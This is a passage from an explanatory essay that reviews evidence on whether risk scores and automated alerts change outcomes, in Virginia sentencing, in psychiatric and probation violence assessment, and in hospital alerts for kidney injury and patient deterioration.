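Judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, and in Virginia's risk score, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because teenagers and people in their early twenties are more impulsive and many of them grow out of crime. In the working paper, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older offenders with the same score and guideline sentence. Among sentences given by the same judge, those for offenders under 23 were about 23% shorter,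 according to the appendix.

These judges may have understood the risk. The researchers built their own risk score from court records and found that it did not predict when judges would depart from the official advice, so there is no sign that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes about risk. The judges were also more lenient with women and unemployed people, which fits mercy better than prediction. The company in the earlier example of the hazardous product ignored a good test because other people would bear the harm, whereas a judge who spares a 20-year-old is pursuing an aim the law has long recognised. The risk score doesn't help with that aim because it measures only future crime.

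A second explanation is that prison itself makes people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel out the benefit of incarcerating riskier people. The data do not support this. Offenders just above the cut-off went to jail or prison more often, but were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The size of the three-year effect is a little suspicious, since jailing 6 more people per 100 offenders can hardly prevent 8 from being charged unless longer sentences for the others also helped. The result also loses statistical significance when the outcome is new convictions instead of new charges. But if prison did make this group more likely to reoffend, offenders just above the cut-off should have faced more new charges.

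The third explanation, that the score predicts weakly, has more support. Researchers often measure a score's accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing would get 50%, and Virginia's score gets 58%. The researchers built their own score using machine learning and many more facts about each case, and it got 59%, so a better formula would have made little difference. The people eligible for the score are all fairly similar low-level offenders, and it is hard to tell from a criminal record which of them will offend again.

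The Sentencing Commission's own figures look better. Garrett and Monahan cite a 2012 check in which 12% of low-risk drug offenders were convicted of a new felony within three years of release, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones. The rates were 19% and 38% for theft and fraud offenders. The Commission revised the tool soon afterwards, so Stevenson and Doleac may have evaluated a somewhat different version.

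By rough arithmetic, the score could have been expected to reduce reoffending only slightly. If 1,000 eligible offenders were split evenly into high-risk and low-risk halves, and the score led judges to lock up 15 more of the high-risk half and 15 fewer of the low-risk half, this would produce a 6-point gap in incarceration rates between the halves. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that locking up someone from the riskiest third prevents a new felony charge about 13 percentage points more often than locking up someone from the safest third. At that rate, about 2 fewer people per 1,000 would face new charges, well within the study's margin of error of about 16 per 1,000 in either direction.

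So the study could not have detected a gain of the size this much reshuffling would produce, but it does rule out the large gains some researchers had hoped for. The bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, and a fall near that size would have been obvious in Virginia.

### If judges had followed every recommendation

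Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendations. The appendix includes a version in which every offender below the cut-off avoids jail and prison. In a milder version, those facing prison get 12 months in jail instead, and only those facing jail avoid incarceration. The milder version is closer to practice, since nearly half of the low-risk offenders diverted in 2016 went to jail instead of prison.

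| | Change in share who go to jail or prison | Under-23s relative to older offenders | Black offenders relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges did | No detectable change | +4 points | No detectable change |
| Full compliance, with 12 months in jail for those facing prison | −7.3 points | +7.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Full compliance, with no jail or prison for anyone below the cut-off | −19.3 points | +12.1 points | +3.4 points |

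If judges had always followed the risk score, incarceration would have fallen as the legislature wanted, but young people would have benefited much less than older ones. Probably nobody intended 20-year-olds to make up a larger share of prisoners, and judges prevented much of that shift because they were free to ignore the score. This is the best argument in the Virginia evidence for leaving judges their discretion.

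But the figures for young offenders are relative, which weakens the argument. About 27% of eligible offenders were under 23, so the last row of the table implies that the share of young offenders who went to jail or prison would have fallen by roughly 10 points, compared with more than 20 points for older offenders. The simulation makes leniency mandatory below the cut-off and keeps judges' actual sentences above it, so no one gets a harsher sentence than the judge gave. Young people would be at greater risk from a rule that also fixed sentences above the cut-off, because it would end the leniency that judges now show to young offenders with high scores. In the working paper's simulation of such a rule, incarceration of young offenders rose by 15 points relative to older ones. A legislature could avoid most of this increase by requiring diversion for low scores and leaving judges free to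 be lenient with everyone else.

Such a rule might still increase crime. Some low-risk offenders reoffend, and the evidence from the cut-off suggests that imprisonment prevents some crime while it lasts. The simulations count people in jail or prison but do not estimate how much crime the extra people released would commit, because the researchers considered any such estimate too speculative.

Judges' discretion did not always favour disadvantaged offenders. According to the appendix, Black offenders got sentences about 12% longer than other offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. In the courts that responded most to the score, the gap between Black and white offenders' incarceration rates widened by about 4 percentage points, according to the working paper, although this estimate is only borderline significant.

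### What judges think of the score

Judges refused to divert more than half of the offenders recommended for diversion. Most of these offenders were older, so leniency toward the young cannot explain the refusals. To find out why, Garrett and Monahan sent an anonymous survey in late 2017 and early 2018 to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, who handle felony cases, and 85 replied.

Eight in ten of these judges thought that sentences for drug and property crimes should depend partly on the chance of reoffending, and just as many said they knew the score well. But only about half said they always or almost always considered it, and about a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge reported paying it very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Training for new judges included two slides on the score.

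The judges' most common practical complaint was a shortage of alternatives, such as drug treatment and mental health programmes. Seven in ten rated the supply in their area as less than adequate, and three quarters said that more places would change how they sentenced. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternatives to jail in districts with more treatment available. These districts may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with what the judges said.

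A shortage of treatment limits what any recommendation can achieve. A judge may agree that an offender with a heroin addiction is low-risk and still prefer six months in jail to probation without treatment. Forcing that judge to divert the offender would raise adherence to the recommendations but would not make treatment available, and the offender might do worse than the score predicts.

Supply is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 2016 some judges diverted as few as 7% of their low-risk offenders and others as many as 85%. The survey therefore also covered a stronger measure, which would require judges to give a written reason whenever they declined to divert a low-risk offender. This would make the recommendation a default that judges could override. Six in ten judges expected it to increase diversions, and two thirds opposed it, with several complaining about the extra paperwork.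 One estimated that each explanation would take 3 to 10 minutes.

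## Violence risk assessment in psychiatric care and probation

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used risk scores mainly to decide whom to lock up. Psychiatric staff and probation officers can also try to make a person less dangerous, for example by treating a drug problem or by calming a patient before an argument becomes a fight. Researchers have developed more than 400 tools for assessing how likely someone is to be violent or reoffend. The better ones predict reasonably well, but far more studies have examined their accuracy than whether using them prevents violence.

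### How an assessment should lead to a treatment plan

A structured assessment has a fixed list of risk factors, rules for rating them and an overall judgement of risk. Viljoen and Vincent (2020), in *Risk Assessments for Violence and Reoffending*, describe two ways of reaching that judgement. With an actuarial tool, the assessor combines the ratings using a set formula, as in Virginia. With a structured professional judgement tool, the assessor considers the listed factors, can add others, and decides how risky the person is. Treatment can target factors that can change, such as heavy drinking, but not fixed ones such as past convictions.

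The Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability (START) is a widely studied professional judgement tool. It has 20 items, including impulse control, substance use and social support, and the assessor rates each one twice from 0 to 2, once as a vulnerability and once as a strength. The assessor then marks the items that matter most for the person being assessed and rates the risk of seven outcomes, including violence against others, as low, medium or high (van den Brink, Troquete and colleagues, 2015, *Risk assessment by client and case manager for shared decision making*). The treatment plan should target the marked items.

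The theory behind this is the risk-need-responsivity model, which holds that riskier people should get more intensive help, and that the help should address the problems that contribute to their offending and suit the individual. Several meta-analyses have found that programmes following these principles reduce reoffending more than programmes that don't. A tool could therefore reduce violence by making staff more likely to follow the principles.

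But most tools leave it to staff to decide how to respond to a result. Viljoen and Vincent mention a study in which case managers received the same assessment of an offender with a substance use problem. Their recommendations ranged from Alcoholics Anonymous meetings to 90 days of residential treatment.

### What staff do with the results

Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018), in *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, reviewed 73 studies covering 31,551 psychiatric patients and offenders. They found that staff often complete an assessment and then plan treatment without using it. In one study, 80% of youth probation officers said they used their tool in decisions about services. But when researchers in another study watched 69 meetings between probation officers and probationers, they saw an officer use the tool for case planning only once.

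Staff may have reasons to fill in the forms anyway. An assessor in one of the studies that Viljoen and Vincent cite said the tools "back you up if something goes wrong". An agency can get this protection without changing anyone's treatment. Albright thinks Kentucky's judges got the same kind of protection from a recommendation.

The review's findings on whether riskier people get more help were fairly encouraging. In most studies, they got more supervision or services. In one study, police officers recommended a median of four protective measures for high-risk perpetrators of partner violence and two for low-risk ones. However, only 2 of the 36 studies on this question compared people assessed with a tool to people assessed without one, and staff tend to do more about high-risk people even without a tool.

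Help for specific problems was much less consistent. In 7 of 17 studies, staff addressed few of the needs that the assessments had identified, typically less than half. Another 9 found a "moderate" match, which the reviewers generously defined as 50–69% of needs. In one study of young offenders, probation services addressed an average of 35% of each person's needs. In another, clinicians usually mentioned the young people's family and school problems in their reports, but the probation officers who received the reports provided services for only 31% of needs.

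None of the 17 studies had a comparison group, so these figures might have been even lower without the tools. A gap can also arise when officers take the assessment into account. They may sensibly tackle two serious problems before a third, the right treatment may not exist locally, as Virginia's judges complained, or the client may not turn up.

### Effects on violence, reoffending and detention

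Only 12 of the 73 studies measured violence or offending after an agency introduced a tool. Three were cluster-randomised trials, and two of these found less aggression. Two of the nine non-randomised studies found less violence or offending, including the Arnold Foundation's before-and-after report on Kentucky. Six found no overall change and one had mixed results. Viljoen and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say the tools reduce violence or offending.

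Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose 35% of the people assessed receive treatment only because of the assessment, and treatment cuts their reoffending by a fifth. Overall reoffending then falls by 7%, say from 20% to 18.6%. Even if researchers could randomise people individually, they would need more than 12,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Most studies of violence risk tools are far smaller, so one would expect a null result whether a tool had a modest benefit or none.

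A second review, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019), combined 22 studies covering 1.4 million people accused or convicted of crimes. After agencies adopted a risk assessment tool, the odds of detention or another restrictive placement fell by 37%, and the odds of reoffending fell by 15%. If half of defendants were detained before, for example, a 37% fall in the odds would bring the share down to about 39%. Both effects lost statistical significance once the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias, so the favourable averages depend heavily on those studies.

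### The Dutch trial with outpatients

The one randomised trial in the 2018 review that found no benefit, Risk Assessment and Care Evaluation (RACE), took place in three outpatient forensic psychiatry clinics in the northern Netherlands between 2007 and 2010. Forensic psychiatry treats people whose mental health problems have brought them, or could bring them, into contact with the criminal justice system. *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry* (Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

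The researchers randomised 58 case managers, who were responsible for 632 clients. Case managers in one group carried on as usual. Those in the other completed START for each client, and the client filled in a simplified version about themselves. The case manager and client then compared answers and tried to agree on a treatment plan. The protocol required this conversation but did not specify what to do if the client was at high risk.

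The main outcome was the share of clients with a violent or criminal incident in the last six months of follow-up. This share fell from 21.7% at the start to 12.7% with usual care, and from 21.3% to 18.1% with the assessments. After adjustment, the odds of an incident were 1.46 times as high in the assessment group (confidence interval 0.89 to 2.44), which is not statistically significant. The lower end of the interval is an 11% reduction in the odds, so a large benefit from this programme, as the clinics delivered it, looks unlikely. The result is still consistent with a gain of the size calculated above.

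Clients in the assessment group were supposed to go through the process more than once, but only 23% did, and only 65% went through it at all. Clients who got the full programme fared no better than the control group, though this comparison is less reliable than the main one because they may have differed from the rest. Clients had been in care for about two years on average when they joined the study, so their case managers may already have known them well and made the most obvious changes.

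Another possibility is that case managers saw problems they could not fix. Troquete and colleagues give a client's poor finances and a destructive relationship as examples. The trial did not record whether treatment changed in response to the assessments, so nobody can tell whether treatment plans stayed the same or changed without helping.

Shared planning may also have shifted treatment away from the causes of violence. Some supporters of the risk-need-responsivity model argue that improving an offender's quality of life does not reduce crime unless treatment also addresses the problems behind the offending. Case managers and clients disagreed about what those problems were. Van den Brink and colleagues found that when a case manager marked an item as a critical vulnerability, the client marked the same item only 28% of the time. A plan that satisfied both would often have had to leave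 out something the case manager considered important.

The higher rate in the assessment group might be partly due to better recording, since case managers logged the incidents themselves and those using START had more reason to look for warning signs. Researchers who did not know each client's group also found no benefit when they interviewed clients, but only about a quarter of clients completed both interviews. In her doctoral thesis, *START-ing Risk Assessment and Shared Care Planning in Out-patient Forensic Psychiatry*, Troquete (2014) concluded that the evidence was too limited to advocate or oppose the systematic use of such tools.

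### Two trials on hospital wards

Both trials with favourable results took place on acute psychiatric wards, where staff are with patients day and night. *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008) reports the larger trial, from German-speaking Switzerland. Nurses rated each new patient twice a day for the first three days, using a version of the Brøset Violence Checklist. They noted whether the patient was confused, irritable, boisterous, threatening people or attacking objects, and added their overall impression. The total score was between 0 and 12.

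According to the form, fewer than 1 in 100 patients who scored 0 to 3 would physically attack someone during the next shift, compared with 1 in 10 who scored 7 to 9 and 1 in 4 who scored 10 or more. For scores of 7 or more, the form advised staff to discuss preventive measures from a printed list, such as relaxation exercises or one-to-one observation. For scores of 10 or more, it advised the whole team to meet and consider immediate action.

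In their summary, the researchers call this evaluation of preventive measures mandatory, but they left each ward to organise it and did not record whether staff followed the advice, so it was closer to a recommendation. The measures themselves were entirely up to staff.

The trial compared four wards randomised to use the checklist with five randomised to wait, for three months before the change and three months after.

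| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Checklist wards, before and after | Control wards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Severe aggressive incidents | 13.3 → 7.8 | 11.2 → 9.5 |
| Physical attacks | 8.4 → 4.9 | 5.7 → 5.3 |
| Coercive measures, such as seclusion or forced medication | 24.0 → 17.5 | 10.9 → 12.0 |

Severe incidents fell by 41% on the checklist wards and by 15% on the control wards. However, the checklist wards started out worse on all three measures, and all their managers had described aggression as a big or very big problem beforehand, compared with two of the five control managers. Wards in an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway, and the two groups had nearly the same rate of attacks afterwards. Some of the apparent benefit is therefore probably a return to normal, although that doesn't explain why severe incidents ended up somewhat lower on the checklist wards.

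Five more wards chose to adopt the checklist, and their severe incidents fell by 52%. Staff who were keen on the checklist may have made better use of it, but they may also have been improving their wards in other ways.

The second trial, in Rotterdam, was smaller and compared two wards that used the tools with two control wards. Nurses completed the Brøset checklist and another short scale every day of each patient's stay, and longer scales once a week. Aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on the wards with the tools and rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on the control wards. Staff secluded patients about equally often in both groups, but staff using the tools released them much sooner, perhaps because they could tell from the daily scores when a patient had calmed down.

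As part of the routine on the Rotterdam wards, the team discussed the ratings every day and again at weekly treatment meetings, with support from a nurse specialist. At the weekly meetings they could decide to watch a patient more closely or end a period of seclusion, but no score triggered a particular step. With only two wards in each group, a change of manager or a few difficult patients could account for much of the difference. In both ward trials, the nurses who recorded incidents knew which group they were in.

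However, *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards* (Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues, 2016) later studied routine use of the same checklist on 15 wards and did not find a clear reduction in aggression.

### Less restraint in a Danish hospital

*Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* (Hvidhjelm, Brandt-Christensen and colleagues, 2022) examined the use of mechanical restraint, meaning straps or belts that hold a patient down, in a secure forensic hospital near Copenhagen. Staff used it 82% less often during periods when a patient had an up-to-date START assessment. The rate was 0.03 episodes per patient per month, compared with 0.18 at other times.

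The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. Five of the eight units began training in 2013, two in 2014 and one in 2016. The analysis covered only 50 men, all of whom had been seriously aggressive during their first month in the study.

The researchers counted a patient as exposed to START only from his first assessment until six months had passed without another. They did not analyse the units as randomised, which would have meant counting every patient in a unit from the date the unit adopted START. Some units stopped assessing patients for a while because they had lost key staff, and those months counted as time without START. A unit short of experienced nurses may well restrain more patients whether or not it is assessing them.

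Another problem is that the analysis did not adjust for date, though it did adjust for unit, age, diagnosis, drug use and time in hospital. In 2014 the Danish government ordered hospitals to halve their use of mechanical restraint by 2020. Units adopted START one after another, so more of the time with START fell in the later years, when pressure to avoid restraint was greater.

Restraint is also a staff decision, so its use can fall without any patient becoming less violent, and in principle even while assaults rise. Hvidhjelm and colleagues chose it as their outcome because Danish law requires hospitals to report every episode, whereas staff often fail to report violent incidents. That is a fair reason, and being strapped to a bed is a harm in itself. But the 82% is a measure of coercion, and we can't infer from it how many assaults START prevented.

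Some indirect evidence suggests that patients also behaved better. High scores on the Brøset checklist, which nurses filled in three times a day, were 36% less frequent during START periods, but the nurses knew about the programme. A before-and-after study of START at another secure hospital, also with 50 patients, found no significant change in aggression or self-harm over three months.

### Whether training and guidelines make the difference

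The 2018 review suggests that tools work better when agencies train staff in managing risk and give them guidelines on what to do with the results. The evidence for this is reasonably good when the outcome is staff decisions. In one study of youth probation offices, after officers completed the standard training on a risk tool, their decisions still had no significant relationship to the young people's risk levels. A relationship appeared only after the offices adopted policies on how to use the tool. Dutch researchers found that planned supervision became more appropriate and decisions more consistent when they added guidelines to another tool.

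The evidence is much weaker for violence itself. Two studies came close to a direct test by supplementing a checklist for short-term aggression, one with a five-day training course and the other with guidelines on managing risk. Neither found a further reduction in aggression. In a training programme for probation officers, the clients of trained officers reoffended less. But the officers also learned how to talk to clients about the attitudes behind their offending, so the benefit may have come mostly from better counselling rather than from the risk score.

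The ward trials and the RACE trial may have had different results for other reasons. The Brøset checklist predicts what a patient will do in the next few hours, and a nurse who sees a high score can talk to the patient immediately. The outpatient case managers in the RACE trial were trying to prevent incidents over many months, in homes and streets they rarely saw. They also used their tool much less often, at most a few times per client. Any of these differences could matter more than the advice printed on the Swiss form.

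No trial here required staff to take a particular action at a particular score. On the Swiss figures, three out of four patients in the highest band would not attack anyone during the next shift. Requiring staff to spend half an hour with each patient in that band might be worthwhile, since the time would not be wasted on someone who was only frightened or confused. But if staff had to seclude them all, they would lock up three patients who would not have attacked anyone for every one who would.

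## Hospital alerts for kidney injury and for patients getting worse

General hospitals have tested alerts on far more patients than psychiatric wards have. In the earliest of these trials, a doctor or nurse only got a message. In later ones, a specialist came to the bedside or a nurse had to visit the patient within 20 minutes. If alerts fail only because people are free to ignore them, the later trials should have shown better results.

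### Why kidney alerts looked promising

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Infections, major surgery, dehydration and some drugs can cause it. It affects up to 18% of general inpatients and more than half of patients in intensive care, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

Injured kidneys remove less creatinine, a waste product from muscle, so it builds up in the blood. A computer can spot the injury by comparing each new blood test with earlier ones. The usual definition is a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times its lowest level in the previous week. The injury reaches stage 2 when creatinine has doubled, and stage 3 when it has tripled or the patient needs dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood.

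Doctors often miss acute kidney injury. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* (Sykes, Nipah and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2009 British inquiry into patients who died with the condition. The inquiry found an unacceptable delay in recognising 43% of the injuries that began in hospital. An alert ought to help if the main problem is that doctors don't notice the injury.

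### From a bare message to general advice

In a trial published in 2015, Wilson and co-authors tested an alert on its own at one American hospital. The system paged the clinician in charge of the patient and a pharmacist within an hour of detecting a kidney injury, and included a link to treatment guidelines. Sykes and colleagues report that the 1,201 patients in the alert group did no better than the 1,192 who got usual care. Their odds of dying were 1.16 times as high (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.68) and their odds of dialysis 1.25 times as high (0.90 to 1.74). Doctors managed the two groups similarly and did not refer significantly more of the alert group to kidney specialists, so the alert had little chance of improving outcomes.

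In a trial published in 2021, Wilson and co-authors then tested alerts without treatment advice on 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Li and colleagues report that at the non-teaching hospitals more patients died with alerts than with usual care. This may be chance, because a trial split into enough subgroups will often show an alarming result in one of them. Or doctors with less specialist support may have responded to the alerts by giving unnecessary treatment. The principle that extra information can't hurt assumes that people respond to it well, but a busy doctor may not respond well to an ambiguous warning.

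In Li and colleagues' trial at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, the alert included advice. The system texted doctors, advising them to optimise the patient's circulation, stop unnecessary drugs that can damage the kidneys, adjust antibiotic doses and use dialysis if necessary. It also gave the phone number of the kidney consultation service. The advice was optional and the same for every patient, so it counts as a recommendation.

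| | Alert group (1,123 patients) | Usual care (1,085 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within 2 days | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Urine test within 2 days | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers within 3 days | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Kidney injury noted in discharge record | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Injury progressed to a higher stage | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 18.8% | 15.9% |
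| Death within 28 days | 35.6% | 34.0% |

The differences in care (the first four rows) are far too large to be chance, but the differences in outcomes (the last three) are not statistically significant. Kidney function, the trial's main outcome, also fell by about the same amount in both groups. One weakness is that the researchers had to drop more than half of the 4,536 patients after randomisation, because the system could not screen out everyone who was ineligible.

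Doctors in Nanjing responded to the alert, so it must have failed because of what they did. Several of the changes only improved monitoring, such as urine testing, which doesn't treat the injury. Fluids help patients who are dehydrated but can overload those who are not. Stopping harmful drugs seems the most likely way to help, but painkillers were the only drugs on the researchers' list that doctors used significantly less often, and this affected just 6 patients in 100. If stopping them halved a patient's chance of getting worse, from 30% to 15%, the rate for the whole group would fall by only 0.9 percentage points. The confidence interval for that outcome runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 2.5, so the trial could easily have missed such a benefit.

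An earlier Belgian study in intensive care had a similar result. Sykes and colleagues report that 29% of patients got early treatment while a phone alert was running, compared with 8% before and 10% after. Deaths and the severity of kidney injury did not change.

### Specialists who write to the doctor or visit the patient

General advice is easy to skip because the doctor still has to work out how it applies to a particular patient. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) tested recommendations that specialists wrote for individual patients. Whenever the computer detected an injury, a "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist wrote the recommendations within an hour. The trial covered 4,003 patients at seven hospitals in Connecticut, Rhode Island and Maryland.

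The team wrote recommendations for every patient before randomization determined whether the patient's own doctors would see them, so the researchers could measure how much of the advice doctors would have followed anyway. Within 24 hours, doctors had implemented 33.8% of the recommendations they received and 24.3% of those they never saw. Seeing the recommendations therefore raised the implementation rate by only 9.5 percentage points, and the 34% figure alone overstates the team's influence.

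Patients did not benefit from the notes. Within two weeks, 19.8% of patients whose doctors got the notes progressed to a higher stage of kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% under usual care. The difference was 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.1 to 3.8).

By the time creatinine rises, the kidneys have already lost some function, so all these alerts may come too late. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tried to intervene before the injury. They enrolled 180 patients at the University of Chicago's hospital who had no sign of kidney injury yet but had a raised ESTOP-AKI score, a machine-learning score that predicts kidney injury from vital signs and laboratory results. For 89 of them, a kidney specialist consulted in person, wrote a structured note and spoke to the patient's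 doctors, all within six hours. The other 91 got usual care.

The score worked about as well as expected. It predicted that 12% of these patients would develop an injury of stage 2 or worse, and 16% did. But the consultations didn't help. Some degree of kidney injury developed in 42% of patients who had a consultation and 36% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With only 180 patients, the trial could not detect a modest reduction in serious injuries. The odds of stage 2 injury or worse were 1.78 times as high with a consultation, but the confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 4.13. The trial is more informative about the average rise in creatinine, where the researchers had planned to detect a difference of 0.35 mg/dL. Creatinine rose by 0.08 mg/dL more with a consultation (standard error 0.07, interval roughly −0.06 to 0.22), so a benefit of the size they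 hoped for is very unlikely.

### Whether the doctors or the treatments failed

In Chicago, the patients' own doctors still didn't have to follow the specialists' advice. They fully followed 48% of the 270 recommendations and ignored 44%. They fully followed 41% of those on drugs and fluids, which probably matter most. Churpek and colleagues suggest that low adherence may have contributed to the null result.

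Doctors seem to have been less willing to act because the patients had not yet developed a kidney injury. A few usual-care patients also saw a kidney specialist, mostly because they had developed an injury, and their doctors fully followed 68% of the advice on drugs and fluids. That figure comes from only 22 recommendations for at most seven patients, but the pattern makes sense because stopping a useful drug to protect kidneys that still work is hard to justify. Most patients in the trial never developed an injury, so for many of them ignoring the advice did no visible harm.

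However, good preventive care can reduce kidney injury. Churpek and colleagues describe BigpAK-2, an international trial published in 2025 with 1,180 surgical patients whom a urine test had identified as high-risk before their creatinine rose. Injury of stage 2 or worse developed in 14.4% of patients assigned to a care bundle, a fixed set of protective measures, and in 22.3% of those under usual care. Adherence in the bundle group was only 47%, about the same as in Chicago, but it was 5% under usual care. The trial therefore produced a gap of 42 percentage points in the care that patients received, compared with 9.5 points for the kidney action team.

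These figures suggest that low adherence does not fully explain the kidney action team's failure, and that the advice itself does less for patients whose kidneys are already injured. If benefit is proportional to the gap in care, a gap of 9.5 points should have reduced bad outcomes by about 7.9 × 9.5 / 42 = 1.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval in that team's trial extends only to a reduction of 1.1. The comparison is crude, because one trial counted complete bundles and the other counted single recommendations, and their patients and outcomes also differed.

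In that case, making the kidney action team's recommendations compulsory would have created a lot of work for little benefit, because requiring a treatment doesn't make it effective. Requiring a response makes more sense before the injury, when the treatment tested in BigpAK-2 seems to work. The Chicago trial does not settle whether a response should be required, because more than half of the recommended care was never fully delivered.

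### Before-and-after studies and the pooled evidence

Hospitals that compared their results before and after introducing kidney alerts often reported large gains. In one British study that Sykes and colleagues describe, 30-day survival rose from 76.3% to 80.5% over six months of alerts, a care bundle and staff training. In Liverpool, deaths in hospital fell by 23% after a programme that also included specialist kidney nurses.

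Alerts can make survival look better without helping anyone, because they pick up mild cases that doctors used to overlook. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 cases and 24 of the patients die, so 76% survive. It then installs an alert that finds another 20 patients with mild cases, 1 of whom dies. Now 25 of 120 patients die and survival is 79%, although every patient got the same treatment as before. Randomised trials avoid this problem because the computer finds cases the same way in both groups. Two later British trials of care bundles, which Churpek and colleagues cite, found no significant reduction in worsening injury or dialysis. Staff completed the bundle for 40% of patients in one trial and 19% in the other.

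One favourable before-and-after study is harder to dismiss, because the alert reached doctors as they were making the relevant decision. The dye used in some scans can damage weak kidneys. When doctors ordered such a scan for a patient with reduced kidney function, a computer alert interrupted them with a suggestion to give preventive treatment. Sykes and colleagues report that the share of patients given this treatment rose from 25% to 55%, and that fewer developed kidney injury from the dye. This evidence is promising but not strong, because the study had fewer than 500 patients and did not randomise them.

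*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Six of the studies were randomised trials.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 patients without alerts | Per 1,000 patients with alerts | Risk ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 167 | 161 | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) |
| Progression to a higher stage | 190 | 173 | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99) |
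| Dialysis | 59 | 68 | 1.16 (1.05 to 1.28) |

The data make a 10% reduction in deaths unlikely. The extra dialysis may mean that doctors started it earlier for patients who needed it, or that they gave it to some who would have recovered without it. Without a clear fall in deaths, the extra dialysis is hard to count as a success.

The randomised trials on their own did not establish that alerts reduce progression. Only five studies measured it, and the reduction was larger in the four that combined the alert with a care bundle or recommendations (risk ratio 0.85). The fifth, which gave no advice, was the randomised six-hospital trial from 2021. This difference could mean that a stronger response works better. But the four studies with advice include both of the non-randomised ones, one of which had more than 15,000 patients, so the apparent benefit of adding advice may come from weaker study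 designs.

### Paging a nurse about a patient who is getting worse

Kidney alerts may be an unusually hard case, since doctors can do little once the injury has happened. When a ward patient's breathing or blood pressure is starting to fail, doctors have more options, such as giving oxygen, fluids or antibiotics, or moving the patient to intensive care. Warning signs often appear hours before a collapse, so there should be time to act.

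*A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes an alert built at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis from 36 routine measurements, such as breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. Of the patients who triggered the alert, 15.2% later went to intensive care, compared with 2.9% of other patients. Those who triggered it were also almost nine times as likely to die. The alert typically came about a day before the transfer to intensive care.

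The researchers tested the alert on eight wards in 2011. On four, the system paged the nurse in charge, who had to assess the patient and phone the responsible doctor, or call an emergency team if the patient already looked very ill. On the other four, the computer stored the alerts without sending them. Among patients who triggered an alert, 16% on the wards with pages and 14% on the wards without went to intensive care, and 11% and 10% died. Neither difference was statistically significant.

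This was more than information, because the nurse had instructions to phone the doctor. But the instructions did not cover what the doctor should do after answering. The researchers suggest that the trial may have failed because it relied on phone calls and did not link the alert to a specific, effective treatment.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many unimportant alerts tend to pay less attention to all alerts, including the important ones. Sykes and colleagues list this "alert fatigue" among the reasons that kidney alerts don't lead to action, and note that staff often defer or override alerts. The Nanjing system sent at most three messages per patient to avoid alert fatigue.

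In St. Louis, Bailey and colleagues set the threshold so that each ward would get one or two alerts a day. At that threshold, the system missed 59% of the patients who later went to intensive care. Even so, for every alerted patient who went to intensive care, between five and six did not. Some of those patients were still seriously ill, but a nurse who calls a doctor for six patients and sees only one transferred may soon become less insistent.

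The false-alarm rate was also much higher in the trial than in development. The researchers had aimed to flag 2.4% of patients who would not need intensive care, but the model flagged 10.4%. A likely reason is that they had set the threshold using one 24-hour period per patient, whereas the live system recalculated the score whenever new data arrived and sent an alert if any score was too high. A patient who stayed for a week therefore had many more chances to trigger a false alarm. This can happen with any test that people validate once and then run repeatedly.

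Alert fatigue can make a more sensitive alert less useful. Suppose 100 patients are going to deteriorate. A strict threshold flags 40 of them and staff respond to 80% of alerts, so 32 patients get help. A looser threshold flags 60 but causes far more false alarms, so staff respond to only half of all alerts. Only 30 patients then get help, and staff have more work. Requiring staff to respond to every alert would prevent this drop, but they would then spend much of their time on patients who don't need help.

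### Sending a nurse within 20 minutes

The St. Louis group then tried a stronger response. In *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the same algorithm alerted the hospital's rapid response team, which consists of a nurse, a doctor in training and a respiratory therapist. The nurse had no other clinical duties and had to respond to every alert within 20 minutes. The trial randomised 571 patients who triggered an alert, and the system hid the alerts for half of them.

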